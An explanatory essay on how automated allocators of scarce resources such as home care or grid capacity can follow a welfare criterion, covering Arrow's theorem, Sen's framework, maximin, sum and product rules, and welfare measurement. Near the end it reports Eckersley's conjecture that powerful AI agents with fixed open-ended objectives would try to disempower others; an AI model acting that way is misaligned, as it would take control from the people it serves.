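# Giving an automated allocation system a fixed welfare criterion

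## What it means to give an allocator a welfare criterion

An allocator is a system that decides who gets how much of something scarce, or ranks people so that others can decide. Such systems help allocate donated organs, subsidised housing, care at home and space on a power grid, and software now does much of this allocation. A welfare criterion is a rule that ranks the possible allocations by how well each person's life goes under them. The best-known criteria come from moral philosophy. Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, while John Rawls argued for giving priority to the worst off. Social choice theory, a field of both economics and philosophy, studies how such rules combine many people's interests into a single ranking.

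Suppose an authority allocates hours of home care (help with washing, dressing and meals) and instructs its system to "put the worst off first". A programmer implementing this instruction would have to ask what it means. Does "worst off" refer to people's situation before the hours are allocated, or after? How should the system determine who is worst off? If an extra hour would help the worst-off person a little and somebody else a great deal, who should get it?

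Institutions answer the first of these questions in different ways, and Das (2022) distinguishes three in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*. Most of the US homelessness system serves the people who are worst off before the allocation. Elite public schools may take the pupils who will be best off afterwards. Battlefield medics treat the people who will gain the most, passing over those who will recover anyway and those they cannot save.

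"Worst off first" differs from the homelessness rule, though the two sound alike, because serving the neediest person first can leave somebody else in a very bad position. Suppose two people would have welfare of 10 and 12 without care, on a scale of 100. The authority has ten hours of care to give, and each hour adds three points. If the needier person can use all ten hours and the system serves her fully before it turns to the other, they end up at 40 and 12. If each gets five hours, they end up at 25 and 27. An authority that cares about how the worst-off person fares in the end should prefer the even split.

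Australia's home-care program combines a queue with some spreading of this kind. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home* (2025) describes four priority categories (urgent, high, medium and standard), with people in more urgent need served earlier. When demand is high, the department may give people 60% of their funding at first and the remaining 40% once money becomes available. People in the urgent category always get the full amount.

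### The parts of an allocation problem

The authority has to supply three things to turn its request into something a system can follow. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets them out for engineers who automate shared infrastructure. The paper's mathematics uses costs to be minimized, where this account uses welfare to be maximized, but the structure is the same.

The first is the set of feasible allocations, which are the only ones the system can choose, even if others would be better. For home care, this set depends on the budget, the number of care workers, the travel time between clients and any legal minimum for each person.

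The authority also needs a welfare measure, which gives each person a number under each feasible allocation. Welfare here means how well a person's life goes, or the part of it that the allocation affects. Nobody observes this directly, so allocators use proxies. Das mentions quality-adjusted life years in medicine, the MELD score for the severity of liver disease, and the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that scores the vulnerability of homeless people. On the last two, a higher score means that someone is doing worse.

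A welfare criterion can often be written as a function F. If X is the set of feasible allocations and wᵢ(x) is the welfare of person i under allocation x, the allocator's task is to find the x in X with the highest value of F(w₁(x), …, wₙ(x)). Because F depends only on individuals' welfare, it leaves out much of what institutions actually use. Das also lists waiting time, lotteries, quotas and rules such as "women and children first". An authority that wants to honour these has to build them into the feasible set or accept that it is not following a pure welfare criterion.

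Keeping the three parts separate helps because any of them can cause the same complaint. When a frail man gets too few hours, the cause may be a small budget, a questionnaire that misses his falls, or a rule that gives other people's gains more weight. A better criterion would not make the questionnaire record his falls.

### Three kinds of allocator

Allocators differ in where they hold the criterion. It is easiest to find in an optimiser, a program that searches the feasible allocations for the one that scores best on an explicit objective. Hall and colleagues give the example of households with solar panels on a local grid that cannot absorb all the power they generate, so the operator has to curtail some households, which means refusing part of their output. One rule minimises the total power refused. Another minimises the largest amount that any single household loses. A third maximises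 the sum of the logarithms of the accepted amounts, and it never shuts a household out completely, because the logarithm falls without limit as a household's accepted amount approaches zero. With the same panels, cables and weather, switching between these rules means changing one line of the program, and anyone who can read that line can see which rule is in force.

A points or ranking formula is more common in public services. It converts answers to a questionnaire into a score, and the score into a place in a queue or an amount of help. In the Australian program, an assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers into a digital tool. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* calls the tool's method a "rules-based algorithm" that classifies people into funding levels. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last,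 someone’s listening* reports that there are eight levels, from 10,731 to 78,106 dollars a year, and that the scoring is based on experts' estimates of how much support people with given answers would need. There is no public evidence that anyone checked those estimates against how people fared with the care they received.

Each US state designs its own rules for who gets home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and how much they get (Osman, Paul and Weil, *Calculated Need*). In 2016, Arkansas changed its allocator of home care hours from nurses to a formula, the Resource Utilization Groups methodology, which the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* calls an objective tool. In May 2018, a judge ordered the state to stop using the formula, which set hours for about 8,000 people, because the department had not given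 adequate public notice (Associated Press, 2018).

A formula of this sort only implies a welfare criterion. Its designers choose how many points to give for a fall, for living alone or for memory loss, and together those choices determine whose needs take priority. "More urgent needs first" sets the order of a queue, but not how much benefit to others the authority would give up to help the person at the front, and the authority may never have decided that. This gap matters more when staff cannot correct the result. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, called for a change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He criticised the system's design, oversight and legal basis, but SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* points out that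 his inquiry did not measure whether the algorithm's results were clinically right.

The newest kind of allocator is a language model instructed in ordinary words. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave several models pairs of households that had asked for help with homelessness. They described two services, emergency shelter and the scarcer transitional housing, and asked the model which household to prioritise for transitional housing. Their prompt mentioned "household need and available resources" but named no criterion, so the model had to supply one. The full rankings they built from these comparisons varied between runs of the same model, between models, and between the models and the official vulnerability scores.

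A model given no criterion still favours some allocations over others. The *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark that has language models allocate scarce resources, found that most of them favoured total welfare even when this led to severe inequality. Threats or temptations in the prompt could push them towards fairer but less efficient allocations. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may behave differently, but they too have no line of code that holds the criterion, so an authority can learn which rule a model follows only by testing it.

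### Scales and criteria

Which criteria make sense depends on what the welfare numbers mean. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. A cardinal scale also gives the relative sizes of differences, like the finishing times. Ordinal information can show that a client is better off with eight hours than with four, and better off with four than with none. The authority needs cardinal information to say that the first four hours help her twice as much as the next four. Neither kind of scale, by itself, allows welfare comparisons between two people.

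Four criteria are common, each with variants in wording. Under the sum criterion, the best allocation has the largest total welfare. Under maximin, it is the one whose worst-off person has the most welfare. Under the product criterion, which economists call Nash welfare and engineers call proportional fairness, it has the largest product of people's gains over a stated benchmark, such as receiving nothing. Under the equality criterion, it has the smallest differences in welfare.

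The three rules for solar power correspond to the first three of these criteria if we assume that losing a unit of power is equally bad for every household. Minimizing the total power refused follows the sum criterion, minimizing the largest individual loss follows maximin, and the rule with logarithms follows the product criterion, with complete curtailment as the benchmark.

### Four allocations for three people

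Suppose the home-care authority has three clients, A, B and C, and four feasible allocations, P, Q, R and S. Assume for the moment that the welfare numbers are cardinal, that they mean the same thing for all three clients, and that the benchmark, zero, is the welfare each would have with no care.

| Allocation | A | B | C | Total | Lowest | Product | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
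| P | 90 | 60 | 10 | 160 | 10 | 54,000 | 80 |
| Q | 50 | 40 | 30 | 120 | 30 | 60,000 | 20 |
| R | 70 | 50 | 20 | 140 | 20 | 70,000 | 50 |
| S | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 15,625 | 0 |

An allocator using the sum criterion chooses P, where the total is 160 and C has 10. One using maximin chooses Q, where C has 30 but the total is 40 points lower.

The product criterion picks R because it responds to proportional changes. Moving from Q to R raises A's welfare by 40% and B's by 25%, and lowers C's by a third, so the product rises by a factor of about 1.17 (1.4 × 1.25 × 0.667). Moving from R to P would halve C's welfare, and the gains of 29% for A and 20% for B are too small to offset this.

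The equality criterion picks S, where there are no differences, even though A, B and C are all better off under Q. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which ranks one allocation above another if it makes everyone better off. Hall and colleagues show that standard measures of inequality have the same problem. In their example, two people bear costs of 1 and 2 under one decision and of 3 and 3 under another. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same, is 1/6 for the first decision and 0 for the second. A system that minimised the index would therefore choose the decision that is worse for both people. Hall and colleagues accept that such measures can be useful for describing how unequal a system is, but they object to making them the target.

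Someone could easily take the authority's original request to "put the worst off first" as a call for equality and program the system to shrink the gaps between clients. The result would be S, where C, the client the request was meant to help, has 25 points instead of the 30 C would have in Q.

The example also shows why the type of scale matters. Replacing every number in the table with its logarithm preserves their order, so on an ordinal reading nothing has changed. Maximin still picks Q, but the sum criterion now picks R instead of P, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original numbers. An authority that knows only the order of its clients' welfare levels can apply maximin, but it has no basis for adding those levels.

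### Two doubts about the request

The calculation above was easy because it assumed that a point of welfare means the same for A, B and C. One objection to the whole project is that no such assumption can be justified, so any way of combining people's welfare is arbitrary. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is the most famous source of this worry. If a different office scored C's questionnaire out of 1,000 instead of 100, her welfare would be 100, 300, 200 and 250 under the four allocations. The sum criterion would then pick Q, with a total of 390, and maximin would pick P, where the lowest number is B's 60. The two criteria would have swapped choices, although nobody's life had changed. (The product criterion would still pick R, since every product would be ten times larger.) A clerk could spot and correct this mistake, but it is much less clear how to put one client's pain and another's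 loneliness on the same scale.

The other doubt is that nobody can say which criterion is right. Das holds that none of his three practices is better than the others in all situations. Each of the rules for solar power also has some justification. Hall and colleagues connect the first with laws that promote renewable energy, the second with the duty to give households non-discriminatory access to the grid, and the third with the need to keep investors from facing disproportionate risk. Even a single service can give its staff conflicting signals. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Rank?* that policies often require staff to put the most vulnerable first, while the staff are evaluated on outcomes that favour whoever would benefit most. Better measurement would not settle such a conflict. If the authority had perfectly comparable numbers and chose P over Q, C could still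 ask why her loss of 20 points should count for less than the 60 points that A and B gain between them.

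## What the impossibility theorems rule out and what they leave open

Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem in *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1951 and restated it in the second edition of 1963. He asked which rules can turn several people's rankings of some options into one ranking for the group. The rules he studied use only each person's order of preference. A home-care authority using such a rule would know that clients A and B both rank the four allocations P, R, Q, S, from best to worst, and that C ranks them Q, S, R, P. It would not know that P leaves C with 10 points of welfare and A with 90.

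Arrow left this information out on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", where a utility is a number that represents someone's preferences or welfare. If he is right, the 10 and the 90 are on unrelated scales, and no rule could sensibly use the gap between them.

### Arrow's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions in the form that is now standard:

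- Unrestricted domain: the rule must work whatever order of preference each person turns out to have.
- Social ordering: the result must be a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and it must never go round in a circle.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking must put it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there must be nobody whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever the others want.
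- Independence: the social ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five when there are more than two options. Majority voting, for instance, can fail to produce an ordering. Suppose that client A ranks three allocations P, Q, R, that client B ranks them R, P, Q, and that client C ranks them Q, R, P. Two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

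A common proof of the theorem uses the same pattern of preferences. A set of people is decisive if the social ranking agrees with them whenever they all prefer one option to another, even when everybody else disagrees. The Pareto principle makes the set of all people decisive, and the proof shows that some single person must be decisive too.

The proof first shows that power over one pair of options spreads to all pairs. Suppose a set of people can get P ranked above Q even when everyone else disagrees. Suppose also that its members rank P above Q and Q above R, while everyone else ranks Q above both P and R. The social ranking then puts P above Q because of the set's power, and Q above R because everyone agrees on that, so it must put P above R. The others may rank P and R either way, and Independence means that only people's rankings of P against R can affect how society ranks that pair.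 So the set can also get P ranked above R, whatever the others prefer. Repeating this with other options extends the set's power to every pair.

The proof then shrinks the decisive set. Suppose A and B together are decisive, and give the three clients the circular preferences above. Both A and B prefer P to Q, so society ranks P above Q. If society also ranks P above R, then A has prevailed alone, because B and C both prefer R to P. If it does not, then R is at least level with P and therefore above Q, so B has prevailed alone, because A and C both prefer Q to R. Either way, one client has won a pair against everyone else, and by the earlier argument that client wins every pair. The same reasoning works for any decisive set that splits into two parts, with the parts taking the roles of A and B, so we can start with the whole population and keep shrinking the set until it contains one person,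 who is a dictator.

Theorists have tried to avoid Arrow's impossibility result by weakening its conditions. One idea is to let society rank P above R even when P ties with Q and Q ties with R. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that Arrow's other conditions can all be met if this is allowed. Allan Gibbard then showed that every rule of this kind creates an oligarchy. Society always adopts what the oligarchs agree on, and each of them can stop society from ranking an option above one they prefer.

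A designer can also narrow the range of preferences that the rule must handle. Arrow accepted this where an authority knows that people care only about their own share, which may be true of clients who always want more hours. The restriction has to be severe to help, because proofs of this type typically need only three options that people might rank in any order.

### Using welfare numbers

Sen takes a different approach in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), where the rule receives a number for each person under each option and the theorist states separately which features of those numbers carry information. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) surveys the results that followed.

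A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as a day at 10 degrees in any useful sense, because the ratio depends on the scale. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees. Sen's framework applies the same test to welfare. If a change to the welfare numbers carries no information, it must not change the social ranking.

In symbols, let φ₁, …, φₙ be functions that rescale each person's numbers, and suppose the authority regards the rescaled numbers as equally good descriptions of the facts. For any two allocations x and y, its criterion F must then satisfy

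F(w₁(x), …, wₙ(x)) ≥ F(w₁(y), …, wₙ(y)) if and only if F(φ₁(w₁(x)), …, φₙ(wₙ(x))) ≥ F(φ₁(w₁(y)), …, φₙ(wₙ(y))).

The more ways of rescaling people's utilities the authority has to allow, the fewer criteria rank the options the same way under all of them. Arrow's case allows the most, because each person's utilities can be rescaled by a separate order-preserving function.

Sen proved that adding cardinal information about each client's welfare does not avoid Arrow's impossibility if the authority still has no way to compare clients. The authority could then measure how much each client gains from one allocation compared with another, but each client's scale would have its own zero and its own unit.

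Blackorby and Bossert give a short proof. Independence means that the ranking of P and Q can depend only on people's numbers under P and Q. For C these are 10 and 30. By choosing a new zero and a new unit for C's scale, the authority can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order, such as 0 and 1, or 10 and 1,000. The ranking must stay the same under all these changes, so it cannot respond to the size of the gap. It can use only the fact that C does better under Q, which was already available to Arrow's rules. The size of a gap can be measured only relative to another gap, which requires a third allocation.

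The result is as restrictive as Arrow's. Blackorby and Bossert report that, with these scales, the only continuous criteria that respect the Pareto principle rank allocations by one named person's welfare. (A criterion is continuous if tiny changes in welfare cannot cause jumps in the ranking.) If the authority also requires anonymity, meaning that it makes no difference which client has which number, no criterion remains.

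### Rescaling the example

The four allocations show which comparisons each criterion relies on. The table gives each criterion's choice before and after some changes to the numbers.

| Change to the numbers | Sum | Maximin | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | Q | R |
| Multiply C's numbers by 4 | Q | R | R |
| Add 45 to C's numbers, leave the benchmark at 0 | P | P | P |
| Add 45 to C's numbers and benchmark | P | P | R |
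| Take everyone's logarithm | R | Q | Not defined |

Multiplying C's numbers by 4 gives her 40, 120, 80 and 100 under P, Q, R and S. The totals become 190, 210, 200 and 150, so the sum criterion now selects Q. The lowest numbers become 40, 40, 50 and 25, so maximin now selects R. Every product becomes four times as large, so R still has the largest.

Adding 45 to C's numbers raises every total by 45, so the sum criterion still selects P. Maximin switches to P, where C is still the worst-off client but now has 55, which is more than the lowest number under Q (40), R (50) or S (25). The product criterion also switches to P if the program still measures C's gains from zero. If the programmer corrects the benchmark to 45, which C would now have with no care, her gains are the same as before and the product criterion selects R again.

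Taking logarithms affects the sum criterion and maximin as already described. The product criterion cannot then be applied, because its benchmark is zero and zero has no logarithm.

None of these shifts is an error in itself. If C really is 45 points better off than the first assessor thought, maximin ought to respond. But if the authority has no reason to prefer one set of numbers to the other, its choice between P and Q would depend on how the questionnaire was printed.

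### What each kind of comparison allows

Economists have worked out which criteria remain possible under each assumption. Peter Hammond characterised leximin in 1976, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers characterised both leximin and the sum in 1977, and Kevin Roberts covered the wider range of cases in 1980. Hall and colleagues group these results into four classes for engineers. The table restates them for welfare instead of costs. It assumes anonymity, but if the authority drops that assumption, the sum and product may carry weights.

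| What the authority can compare between people | Rescalings that carry no information | Criterion | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels only | One order-preserving function for everyone | Maximin, once the authority adds an equity condition | Q |
| Differences only | A common multiplier, separate added constants | Sum, possibly weighted | P with equal weights |
| Levels and differences | A common multiplier and a common constant | Mean plus an inequality term | Depends on the term |
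| Nothing, but there is a benchmark | Separate multipliers and constants | Product of gains, possibly with exponents | R |

When only levels are comparable, the authority can say that C is worse off than B but not by how much. The Pareto principle, Independence, continuity and anonymity then allow only criteria that depend on the welfare level at a single position in the order from worst-off to best-off. Maximin uses the lowest position. The conditions also allow a criterion that uses only the best-off client's level and one that uses only the middle client's, and both would choose P.

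Hall and colleagues exclude these alternatives with an equity condition. It applies if a better-off person loses some welfare and a worse-off person gains some, while the two stay in the same order and nobody else's welfare changes. The result must then never rank lower than the original. Only maximin satisfies this condition. A criterion that ranks outcomes by the middle client's welfare fails, for example, because it would count taking from that client to help the lowest one as a loss. The condition is a strong moral claim because it applies however large the loss and however small the gain.

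When differences are comparable, a one-point gain for A is as large as a one-point gain for C, even if nobody knows which of them is better off overall. The surviving criterion is a sum, and the authority can weight people differently for reasons such as legal priority. In the example, P, Q and R tie when C's points count three times as much as the others'. The sum picks P if C's weight is lower and Q if it is higher. Multiplying C's numbers by 4 in the test moved the sum to Q because using a unit a quarter of the size has the same effect as a weight of 4. An authority that sets weights without knowing the units therefore cannot tell how much priority it has given to anyone.

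Full comparability allows the most choice. The criterion takes the average welfare and adjusts it for how people's welfare differs from that average. Hall and colleagues give a version with a dial, γ, that runs from 0 to 1:

F = average − γ × (average − lowest).

At γ = 0 this is equivalent to the sum criterion, and at γ = 1 it is maximin. In the example, it picks P when γ is below 0.4 and Q when γ is above 0.4. If the authority instead subtracts the product of γ, the average and the Gini index, P ranks first for every γ below 1 and ties with Q and R at γ = 1. An instruction to consider both the average and inequality is therefore far from complete, because the result also depends on the inequality term and on γ.

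The product criterion avoids the impossibility when people's scales have nothing in common. As the proof above showed, the size of each person's gap between P and Q can be measured only against a third point, and the benchmark of no care supplies one. C's gain over no care is three times as large under Q as under P, whatever zero and unit her scale has. Moving from P to Q multiplies A's gain by 5/9, B's by 2/3 and C's by 3. Together these changes multiply the product by 10/9, so the criterion ranks Q above P without comparing units on A's scale with units on C's.

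This approach requires a weaker form of Independence, in which the ranking of two allocations may also depend on one fixed reference outcome. Hall and colleagues suggest that engineering systems usually have a natural reference outcome, such as minimal service or a fallback mode. The choice of reference outcome still influences who gets what, so the authority has to defend it.

Fixing the reference outcome in advance is important. Some designers instead put people on a common scale by setting everyone's worst feasible outcome to 0 and their best to 1. On the example's numbers, this gives P a total of 2, R about 1.91 and Q about 1.81. Suppose a revised estimate shows that S, which nobody proposes to choose, would leave A and B with 0 instead of 25. P still has a total of 2, but R rises to 2.11 and Q to 2.22. The choice moves from P to Q, although nothing about P or Q has changed. Hall and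 colleagues warn that anyone who can alter an irrelevant option can manipulate the result of such rules.

A scale with a shared zero that means something, as well as a shared unit, also makes ratios comparable between people. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), Berdoz and Wattenhofer use a family of criteria suited to this case, the power means. For positive welfare numbers and a parameter q other than zero, the power mean is

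((w₁^q + … + wₙ^q) / n)^(1/q).

At q = 1 this is the ordinary average. As q approaches 0 it ranks allocations as the product does, and as q approaches −∞ it approaches maximin. In the example, P ranks highest at q = 0.5, R at q = 0, and Q at q = −1.

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that rules must ignore a range of distributional issues even when welfare levels and differences can both be compared between people. A minimum guarantee such as "nobody should fall below 20" is one example, because it has no fixed meaning if the authority can add 10 points to everyone's score without changing the facts. To use such a threshold, the authority has to say what life at 20 points is like.

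### Continuity and the choice between maximin and leximin

Leximin is meant to break ties that maximin leaves. Suppose the authority found a fifth allocation, T, that gave A 90, B 60 and C 30. Compared with Q, this is 40 points better for A, 20 points better for B and no worse for C. Maximin ranks the two as equal because the lowest number is 30 in both. Leximin then compares the second worst off, who has 60 under T and 40 under Q, and so ranks T higher.

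This tie-break conflicts with continuity. If C had any number below 30 under T, even 29.999, leximin would rank Q above T, but at exactly 30 it reverses the ranking. Continuity requires a ranking that holds as C's number approaches 30 to hold at 30 too. Maximin satisfies continuity here because it ranks the two allocations equally at 30.

If continuity is required, comparable levels therefore lead to maximin. To get leximin, the authority has to replace continuity with other conditions. D'Aspremont and Gevers showed that, for three or more people, leximin is the only criterion that uses levels alone and satisfies anonymity, a minimal equity condition, the strong Pareto principle, and a requirement that people unaffected by a decision have no influence on how it ranks. Under the strong Pareto principle, a gain for one person counts as an improvement if nobody loses.

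Hall and colleagues favour continuity because measurements fluctuate, and near a tie small errors will make the system switch between allocations. Continuity ensures that it switches only between allocations that are almost equally good according to the criterion. Under maximin, however, such a switch can still greatly change someone's welfare. If C's measured welfare under T wavered around 30, the system could switch between T and Q, and A's welfare would swing between 90 and 50, a change to which maximin gives no weight.

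The requirement about unaffected people also narrows the choice under full comparability. Suppose a decision would leave A and B with either 90 and 20 or 60 and 40, and would not affect C. If C has 10, a system using the formula above with γ = 0.5 chooses 90 and 20, because C is the lowest in both cases and only the average matters. If C has 50, the system chooses 60 and 40. C's level therefore changes the choice, which the requirement forbids. Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that this requirement, combined with anonymity, the strong Pareto principle and minimal equity, leaves only leximin and criteria that follow the sum whenever totals differ. Eric Maskin showed in the same year that replacing minimal equity with continuity leaves only the sum.

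Whether to accept the ban is a matter of judgment. Someone who cares about inequality could reasonably reply that B's 20 points should be judged differently when everyone else is far ahead.

### Does Arrow's theorem rule out maximin?

Arrow's theorem does not rule out an allocator that follows a rule such as maximin, though people sometimes infer that it does. Maximin meets Arrow's conditions when they are applied to comparable welfare numbers instead of preference orders. Any list of numbers has a lowest one, so maximin works in every possible case. Those lowest numbers can be put in order, so the ranking has no cycles. If everyone is better off, the lowest number rises, which satisfies the Pareto principle. Comparing two allocations requires only the numbers under those two, which satisfies Independence.

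That leaves dictatorship. C is not a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though maximin ranks the allocations Q, S, R, P, which is exactly her own order. A dictator's preferences prevail whatever anyone's situation is, whereas maximin follows C's order because she is never better off than the others in any of the four allocations. If A's health collapsed and left him with the lowest numbers, maximin would follow his order instead.

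Arrow's theorem does not apply to maximin because maximin uses information that Arrow excluded. Preference orders alone don't show which client is worst off, so maximin cannot be defined in terms of them. Arrow made this restriction explicit. His summary of the result, quoted in the blog post *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, begins "If we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility". Later accounts tend to omit this clause, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe the assumption as often hidden.

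The theorem still prevents an authority that accepts Arrow's view of comparisons from following maximin or the sum. The main option left to that authority is the product criterion with a benchmark. To use maximin, an authority needs grounds for believing that it can tell who is worse off than whom.

### Eckersley's argument against fixed objectives

Other impossibility theorems do not depend on a lack of interpersonal comparisons of welfare. Eckersley (2019) uses them in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* to argue that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a strict objective function, meaning one that ranks every pair of outcomes. He does not base this argument on Arrow's theorem, whose constraints he thinks may not apply to AI systems. He names two such constraints, the lack of interpersonal comparisons and the need for people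 to have an incentive to report honestly. The second is not one of Arrow's conditions but comes from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It is still a practical concern for any allocator that relies on what clients say about themselves.

Eckersley's argument draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations must accept at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. In Eckersley's informal wording, they are roughly these:

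- For any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better (the Repugnant Conclusion).
- Adding a small number of horribly tortured people can be better than adding a large number of people with positive welfare (the Sadistic Conclusion).
- For any perfectly equal population, some population of the same size is better despite having less welfare in total and more inequality (the Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion).
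- One population can be better than another of the same size in which every person is happier (Anti-Dominance).
- It can be bad to add a group of people but better to add a larger group who are worse off (Anti-Addition).
- No number of new and very happy lives can make up for one person's fall from slightly positive to slightly negative welfare (Extreme Priority).

A second theorem by Arrhenius uses only four conditions, and an example with invented numbers shows how they conflict. The example starts with 100 people at a welfare of 90. Raising them to 91 and adding a great many people at 1 is no worse under the first condition, because the original people gain and the new lives are worth living. If the added group is large enough, giving everyone a welfare of 2 instead is no worse under the second condition, which opposes inequality. Raising everyone to 3 is better under the third condition,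 because everyone gains. The huge population at 3 must therefore be better than the original 100 people at 90. But the fourth condition holds that some equal population with very high welfare, which we can take to be these 100 people, is at least as good as any population with very low welfare, so the four conditions cannot all be true.

This circle cannot arise for an allocator with a fixed set of recipients, because no allocation adds anyone. Four of the six conclusions in the earlier list also involve adding people or comparing populations of different sizes. The other two are the Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion and Anti-Dominance. The sum, maximin and product criteria avoid both, but the equality criterion accepts Anti-Dominance when it chooses S over Q, even though A, B and C are all better off in Q.

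Eckersley argues that these theorems matter even at the small scale of present systems, because the same tensions already arise in bureaucracies and decision-support software. He is right that a small scale offers no protection. The home-care authority is protected because its decisions do not affect who exists, but the decisions of some small systems do. His example is a medical system whose allocation of doctors' time, tests and money affects patients' fertility as well as the length and quality of their lives. An organ allocator is a less clear case, since it decides who survives, but its patients already exist, and it can count an early death as low welfare over a lifetime.

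A careless definition can also bring the problem back. Suppose the authority told its system to maximise average or lowest welfare among enrolled clients, and let the system decide whom to enrol. Under P, removing C from the list would raise the average from about 53 to 75 and the lowest number from 10 to 60, without making C any better off. The authority can prevent this by counting everyone who is eligible, whether or not they receive care.

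More broadly, Eckersley expects similar conflicts whenever a system pursues several goods at once, such as well-being, freedom and fairness. He objects to settling them by accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions while people remain uncertain and politically divided. His objection does apply to an allocator with fixed recipients, but as an argument about moral disagreement. Maximin ranks P, Q, R and S without contradiction, so the objection would be that an authority should not act as if it were certain that maximin is right.

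He proposes that systems represent this uncertainty explicitly, and he proves how much of it the theorems require. One method lets the system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. The system must then leave at least two of the conflicting conditions uncertain, because if all but one were certain, they would determine the last comparison. The other method assigns probabilities to rankings. In the circle above, every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 1. At least one condition therefore has a 25% or greater chance of being violated. For a circle of n steps, the minimum is 1/n.

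A system that finds two options incomparable still needs a rule for what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including asking a human, choosing at random and doing nothing, and concedes that none is ideal. For the home-care authority, doing nothing would be the worst, because it would leave all three clients without care.

He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with certain and open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives generally will not. This worry has little bearing on a program that can only choose among P, Q, R and S, but it matters more for a system that can change its own set of options.

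## Measuring welfare and comparing it between people

In the home-care example, C has 10 points of welfare under P and A has 90. The authority can rely on these numbers only if they measure something that makes a life go better, and only if it knows how C's points relate to A's.

### What to measure

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe three families of theories. Hedonists identify well-being with pleasurable experience. Attitude-satisfaction theorists think that a life goes better when the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think that certain goods, such as understanding, close relationships and freedom, improve a life even if the person does not want them.

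An authority that takes the second view cannot simply count satisfied desires. If someone badly wants a good job and would quite like a new bicycle, counting satisfied desires would make the two equally good for her. Most theorists of this kind therefore use preferences, which rank whole situations, so that the job without the bicycle ranks above the bicycle without the job. Preferences also have to be refined, since a person may prefer to give money to charity, which need not benefit her. Her preferences may be circular. She may also be misinformed, like someone who wants to leave home at six because he wrongly thinks he would otherwise miss his train. The refined theory counts only the self-regarding preferences that people would have if they were rational and informed, and no questionnaire records those directly.

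AI systems often estimate preferences from choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, in which the probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U is the person's utility and β measures how reliably she chooses what she prefers. They object that people's mistakes are systematic, because how options are presented affects the choice, and that people construct preferences from deeper reasons and values. A client who turns down an evening visit may value her privacy, dislike the care worker or have misunderstood the offer, and each explanation implies something different about her welfare.

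A hedonist authority would ask clients how they feel, preferably on several ordinary days. It would then have to assume that two people who both answer "6 out of 10" feel about equally good. People also adapt, so a man who has been housebound for years may expect little and report an 8.

John Rawls avoided these problems by measuring resources. His primary goods are things that people need whatever their plans are: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. An authority can find incomes in its records and compare them without asking how anyone feels. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, Amartya Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. A wheelchair user may be much less able to get around than a neighbour with the same income. Measuring happiness could also miss her disadvantage, since she may have a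 cheerful temperament.

Sen proposed measuring capabilities, what a person is able to do or be, such as moving around, eating well or taking part in community life. Home-care assessors already come close to this when they ask whether a client can wash and dress. The authority still has to decide which abilities to measure and how much weight to give being able to climb stairs compared with having company. A client may disagree with those weights, and the method does not require the authority to use hers instead.

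### Robbins's objection to comparisons

The economist Lionel Robbins was the most influential sceptic about comparing welfare between people. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he argued that observation cannot settle whether one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does. We can observe what other people choose and say, but not how their satisfaction compares with our own. He concluded that economists add a value judgement to their science when they claim that a poor man gains more from a pound than a rich man loses by giving it up.

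In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) recalled a story about a high-caste Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could not see how to refute him scientifically. He accepted that policy should treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but insisted that the reasons were ethical. He called the practical implications of his dispute with other economists "very slender".

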